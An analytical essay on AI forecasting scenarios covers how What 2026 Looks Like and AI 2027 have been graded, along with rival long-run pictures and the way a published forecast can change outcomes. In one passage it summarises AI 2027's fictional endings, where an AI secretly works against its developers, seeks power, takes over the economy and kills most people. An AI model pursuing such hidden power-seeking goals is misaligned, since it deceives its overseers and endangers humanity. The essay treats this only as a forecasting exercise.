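Each step added to a scenario is another chance for it to be wrong. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

| Chance of each step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 1% |

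Adding detail to a scenario can't make it more likely, but readers tend to overlook this because detail makes a story easier to believe. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 analysts at a forecasting conference. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. The second group's average estimate was more than three times as high, even though the suspension alone must be at least as likely as the suspension and an invasion together.

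But 11% is only the chance of the exact path, and other paths may lead to the same ending. If events still reach that ending half the time when any of the ten steps fails, the ending has a chance of about 55%. So a critic who shows that one step is unlikely, or an author who makes every step sound reasonable, has shown little about how likely the ending is.

### What authors get in return

Daniel Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021), one of the best-known AI scenarios, before he founded the AI Futures Project, which he now leads. The scenario covers 2022 to 2026 one year at a time. He wrote that repeatedly having to ask what would really happen next made it painfully obvious how little he knew. He sometimes kept a step he found implausible because he couldn't think of a better one. Forecasters who give only a date and a probability may never notice such gaps in their knowledge.

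Writing forwards also reduces a common bias. Kokotajlo pointed out that most storytellers choose an ending and arrange events to reach it, whereas real events aren't arranged to prove a point. An author who writes forwards may still have an ending in mind, but has to get there through steps that readers can dispute one by one.

However, authors can't simply pick the most likely event at each step. Eli Lifland, who helped write a later scenario, explained why in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). If something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month, an author who always picks the most likely outcome will describe two uneventful years, even though the chance of at least one such event in that time is about 52%. A realistic scenario therefore has to include some unlikely events, and the author will probably choose the wrong ones.

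### How "What 2026 Looks Like" turned out

Kokotajlo published his essay more than a year before ChatGPT came out, and thought reality would diverge from it quickly. It held up much better than he expected. He foresaw that chatbots would become popular, that language models would do better by reasoning in steps, and that the United States would restrict exports of AI chips.

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades 35 predictions for the first three years.

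| Year | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 78% |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 44% |
| All three | 19 | 9 | 7 | 54% |

The share of correct predictions fell each year, as we would expect when each year's predictions build on the last. The 2024 predictions still did far better than the chance of getting the whole path right would suggest, because many of them didn't depend on the earlier details and could be right even if those details were wrong.

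Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* lists three of the misses. Kokotajlo expected the chip restrictions in mid-2024 and expected AI to beat people at Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayal, in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He also expected a rise in AI-written propaganda that didn't happen. As with radiology, the technology's capabilities were easier to predict than its effect on people.

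One person graded the essay, and readers remember it partly because it did well. Its record also has no baseline, since hardly anyone else wrote a comparably detailed scenario in 2021. Kokotajlo anticipated this point when he challenged future critics to produce their own scenarios from that year. The essay is still good evidence that a well-informed person could foresee much of AI's development three years ahead. Kokotajlo had meant to continue to human-level AI and beyond, but he later wrote that he "chickened out" and published only the years up to 2026.

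### AI 2027

In April 2025, he and four co-authors continued the story in AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, which follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain. By early 2026, AI helps OpenBrain improve its algorithms 50% faster than people could alone. In early 2027, AI does nearly all of the company's programming, and China steals one of OpenBrain's models. By the end of that year, AI research has accelerated so much that OpenBrain has superintelligence.

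Some employees then find signs that the AI is working against them, and a committee of officials and executives must decide whether to slow down. In one ending, the committee decides not to, and the AI gradually takes over the running of the economy and in 2030 kills nearly everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, the company pauses for a few months, switches to safer methods and keeps control, though it can't be sure at the time that the methods have worked. Lifland told AXRP that the team also tried to write a good ending with a much longer slowdown, but couldn't think of plausible political events that would lead to one.

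AI Futures Project regarded the part of the scenario up to the end of 2026 as much better grounded than the rest, although the whole scenario looks equally detailed. The earlier part mostly extends straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027 onwards, AI's contribution to AI research begins to compound, and AI Futures Project called these effects "inherently much less predictable". In the story, it takes a year to get from AI that can mostly do a research engineer's job to AI that outperforms everyone at everything. AI Futures Project thought this step could go up to about five times faster or slower, so it might take as little as ten weeks or as long as five years.

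AI 2027 describes faster progress than its team as a whole expected. Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it more readable, suggested on Astral Codex Ten that readers treat it as a fast scenario at about the 80th percentile, which means that slower progress was about four times as likely as faster progress. Many readers took the year in the title as the predicted date.

### The grades so far

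*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published by the AI Futures Project in early 2026, assesses the group's own predictions for 2025. For each numerical prediction, it estimates a pace, where 1 means reality kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means it moved half as fast. The overall pace was about 0.65. Most of the qualitative predictions, such as AI agents that impress people but often bungle tasks, were on schedule.

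AI Futures Project graded the predictions again in August. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the pace at 70–90% and used 75% to recalculate dates. The table combines predictions from both rounds.

| Prediction | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
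| Leading company is worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over American rivals, late 2025 | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
| Gap between Chinese and American AI, mid-2026 | About 6 months | About 4 months on one index, perhaps more |
| China merges its AI projects, mid-2026 | Yes | No sign of it |

The overall figures depend heavily on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions for 2025 were about computing power, so the team averaged within each category first, which gave 58–66%. A simple average of all the predictions gave 75%. AI's help with research scored only 17%, but one of the authors explained on Second Thoughts that this was mostly because the team had since lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping at the start, which made the predicted speed look more wrong than it was.

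The rise from 65% to 75% is also an unreliable measure of faster progress, because in August the authors dropped old predictions, including those for mid-2025 test scores, where AI had fallen well short. Real progress may still explain some of the rise. In April, Kokotajlo (2026) said in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that AI had improved at programming faster than he expected over the previous few months.

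Outside graders have been less generous about some details. *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* (2025) checked the scenario after three and a half months and found that AI agents were already behind. AI 2027's later self-assessment marked its description of those agents as correct. Both judgements are defensible because the scenario describes agents that can order a meal but that few people use, and a grader can focus on either the ability or the low use.

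The forecasters use the pace so far, 65% of the predicted rate, to revise their dates. In the scenario, AI advances from automated programming to superintelligence between about 21 and 33 months after publication. Dividing by 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. This calculation assumes that events are following the scenario's path, but more slowly. That works for revenue and test scores, which can grow at 65% of a predicted rate, but not for a yes-or-no event such as a Chinese decision to merge AI companies.

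### Where the grading stops

Every prediction graded so far is about events before human-level AI. Forecasters could predict most of those events by assuming that trends would continue and that people would keep making the important decisions. Good grades for 2025 and 2026 show that the forecasters understand how AI is developing, which is a reason to take their later chapters seriously. But those chapters depend on claims nobody has been able to test.

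Much depends on how far AI speeds up AI research. In the forecast behind the story, AI that can do all of a company's programming makes research five times as fast, and later systems make it 25, 250 and then 2,000 times as fast. Inference Magazine's review, *AI 2027*, argues that researchers already have more ideas than computing power to test them, so hundreds of thousands of automated programmers would mostly be waiting for experiments. The reviewer expected the first step to make research only 1.2 to 3 times as fast. A year's worth of research would take four to ten months, compared with about ten weeks in the scenario. Early progress may look much the same either way, as the growth models show.

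The endings also depend on the AI's goals. *AI 2027* considers several hypotheses about them and adopts one, in which the AI comes to value power and resources for their own sake because they would help with almost any goal. Lifland recalled on AXRP that the team gave this outcome perhaps a 10% or 20% chance. The low figure doesn't refute the ending, since other goals could lead to the same disaster, but it shows how uncertain the team was about what the AI's goals would be. Better grading won't reduce that uncertainty soon because, as a reader's comment on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* points out, nobody can grade a claim that a model shares human goals until something goes badly wrong.

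Finally, the story depends on governments behaving in particular ways. In it, American leaders celebrate when AI seems about to give them a decisive victory over China. Inference Magazine finds this very unrealistic, since the collapse of nuclear deterrence would frighten any government, including the one that seemed to be winning. This view has some historical support, because American leaders decided against a preventive war while only the United States had the bomb.

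### Three other pictures of the aftermath

Other writers have described the world after advanced AI without telling a month-by-month story. They make very different assumptions, and their forecasts differ accordingly.

| Work | Main assumption | Pace of change | What most people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson, *The Age of Em* | AI consists of copied human minds, and ordinary economics applies | The economy doubles about every month | Live on investments, if they have any |
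| MacAskill and Moorhouse | AI can do the work of researchers | A century of technology in under ten years | Struggle to make decisions fast enough |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | AI spreads like electricity | Decades | Direct and supervise AI |

Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) assumes that engineers learn to scan a human brain and run it as software, called an em (short for emulation). Hanson works out the consequences from standard physics, computer science and economics. Since anyone can copy an em, wages fall to roughly what it costs to run one. Employers want the best workers, so most ems are copies of a few hundred exceptionally productive people. A busy em might copy itself for an afternoon's task, then end or retire the copy. Ems crowd into a few hot, dense cities because even short communication delays matter to minds that typically run a thousand times faster than ours.

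Hanson expected this era to last only a year or two before something else replaced it, though to a typical em that would feel like one or two thousand years. He expected his analysis to be useful in at least 30% of the possible futures where his main assumptions held, and in at least 10% of all possible futures.

AI has advanced without anyone copying a human brain. Hanson had thought this unlikely, because AI researchers he asked typically said that their own fields had come only 5–10% of the way to human level in 20 years, a rate that implied two to four centuries in total. This weakens his method as well as his timing. He could apply economics, which describes human beings, to ems because they would have human minds. His forecast about wages may still hold, since it requires only competition and cheap copying of workers. But his forecasts about the friendships, religion and retirement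 of ems have much less support if the workers are language models.

MacAskill and Moorhouse start from the fast growth in AI's research effort and ask how a century of progress in a decade would affect human decisions. They imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, one of the negotiators, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within a day, they would probably have taken a much riskier course. The speedup is equivalent to the last century's technology arriving at its normal speed while people were awake for only 100 minutes a day.

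The forecast that follows is a list of problems likely to arrive close together. It includes new weapons, a small group seizing power with AI's help, the rights of digital minds, and a race to claim resources in space. Many people assume that if we can build a superintelligence that shares our goals, it will solve the rest. MacAskill and Moorhouse give several reasons not to count on that:

1. Some of the problems may arrive before any AI is good enough to solve them.
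2. Some solutions take a long time. If a treaty needs five years of talks and the AI that could help draft it is three years away, waiting for the AI means finishing three years late.
3. Some agreements are easier to reach early. Countries may promise to share power while none of them knows who will have it, but the winner of a race has little reason to.
4. Decisions made beforehand affect who can use the superintelligence and what they ask it to do.

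These arguments hold even if the changes take three decades instead of one. It is less clear that anyone can prepare for the right problems. A committee planning in 1925 for the next hundred years would have known nothing of nuclear fission, computers or the structure of DNA. MacAskill and Moorhouse recognise the difficulty and include "unknown unknowns" in their list. Some of their proposals would help whatever happens, such as building AI tools that improve officials' decisions. Detailed rules for digital minds or property in space are less certain to help.

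Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the idea of a threshold. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that inventing AI methods, developing products and getting people and organisations to adopt those products each happen at their own speed. Even if methods improve very quickly, a hospital has to test a product, change its routines, train its staff and satisfy regulators. They therefore expect AI's effects on the economy to unfold over decades, as electricity's did.

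Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to be adopted slowly, and they don't count its early popularity as evidence against this. A 2024 survey found that about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. They also expect people to stay in charge, with more and more jobs consisting of telling AI what to do and checking that it does it. One of their easily tested predictions is that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections.

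Their argument is weakest when AI can do most of what people do. Factories were slow to adopt electricity because managers and engineers had to redesign them, and electricity couldn't help with that. Human-level AI could redesign routines, train staff and fill in regulators' forms. It could also transform AI research inside a single company before anyone else adopted it, as happens in *AI 2027*. Laws and voters would still slow some things down.

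The two camps disagree less about this than their titles suggest. Later in 2025, members of both teams published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in which they agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology as long as it falls well short of human abilities. They also agreed that the result would not be normal if someone built and deployed a very strong form of AGI in the near future. Much of their dispute is therefore about whether and when such a system will exist.

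### Nearcasts and planning scenarios

In *AI Strategy Nearcasting* (2022), Holden Karnofsky suggested asking what would happen, and what people should do, if transformative AI arrived in a world otherwise much like today's. This avoids guessing about decades of politics and technology. He defines transformative AI as AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In one of his nearcasts, an imaginary company called Magma expects to build such a system within a year, and Karnofsky works out how Magma could try to make it safe with the training methods of 2022.

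A nearcast has fewer steps than an ordinary scenario, so fewer things can go wrong with it. We already know which companies lead, what the laws are and how developers train their models. Anyone can redo the exercise each year with new facts. But the further off the threshold is, the less the world will resemble the nearcast's starting point when AI reaches it. Karnofsky's 2022 nearcasts came before ChatGPT and before any government had an AI safety institute. Weaker AI will also have changed the world by the time stronger AI appears, and a nearcast leaves out most of that change.

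In a 2026 RAND report, Sarma and colleagues advise policymakers to treat AI forecasts as planning scenarios instead of betting on one of them. Herman Kahn began using scenarios to think about nuclear war while working at RAND in the 1950s. The oil company Shell took up the method, and in the early 1970s its planners described a world in which oil-producing countries sharply raised their prices. By most accounts, the scenario helped Shell respond faster than its rivals when prices quadrupled in 1973 and 1974, without the planners having to predict the month or the cause.

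A government using scenarios this way would test each policy in several of them. A ten-year programme to retrain office workers could do a lot of good if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, but would come too late if the world changes as fast as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect. A law that lets officials inspect the largest AI projects could be useful in either case, and could be in place before anyone knows which one is coming.

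Planners who use scenarios still need probabilities. A country can't prepare equally for everything, and officials who have three scenarios without probabilities can easily favour the one that suits them. The choice of scenarios also matters, because if all of them assume that people stay in control, testing policies against them won't show which would fail if people lost control.

### When a forecast changes the outcome

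Scenarios reach far more readers than tables of probabilities do, and readers may act on what they read. The sociologist Robert Merton described in 1948 how a prediction can make itself come true. If enough customers believe a rumour that a sound bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. A warning can also help prevent what it predicts, as Kennedy's fears about the spread of nuclear weapons may have done.

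A public forecast can still be correct if the forecaster allows for how people will react to it, as Herbert Simon showed for election forecasts in 1954. Suppose the risk of an AI disaster is 60% if nobody worries about it, and every ten points in a published forecast prompt enough caution to reduce the risk by five points. A forecast of 60% would reduce the risk to 30% and look alarmist, but a forecast of 40% would be correct because it would reduce the risk to 40%.

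This works only if people react gradually. Suppose instead that the government will halt AI development if the forecast is 50% or more and do nothing otherwise, and that a halt cuts the risk from 60% to 10%. A forecast of 50% or more would lead to a risk of 10%, and any lower forecast would leave it at 60%, so no single published number can be right. The forecaster can still tell the truth by giving two conditional forecasts, 10% with a halt and 60% without one.

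In August 2026, the AI Futures Project announced that its forecasts would from then on assume that AI develops as fast as is technically possible. Its members had not previously been clear about whether their dates allowed for governments slowing AI down. The group has also been trying to get AI developed more slowly than its forecasts now assume. It published tentative proposals for regulating the most advanced American AI that same month, and on 30 September Kokotajlo testified to a US Senate subcommittee. If belief in the dates in *AI 2027* helps persuade Congress to slow AI down, those dates could turn out wrong as a result.

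Inference Magazine notes that countries might start an arms race merely because they think AI could give one of them a decisive advantage. A vivid story in which a few months' lead decides the outcome might persuade some officials to slow down and others to hurry.

Nobody has shown that *AI 2027* has had either effect on policy. If AI falls behind the group's forecasts after new laws come in, it will be hard to tell how much of the delay the laws caused. Forecasters could make that easier by saying beforehand what would count as a deliberate slowdown and how much they would expect it to delay each milestone.
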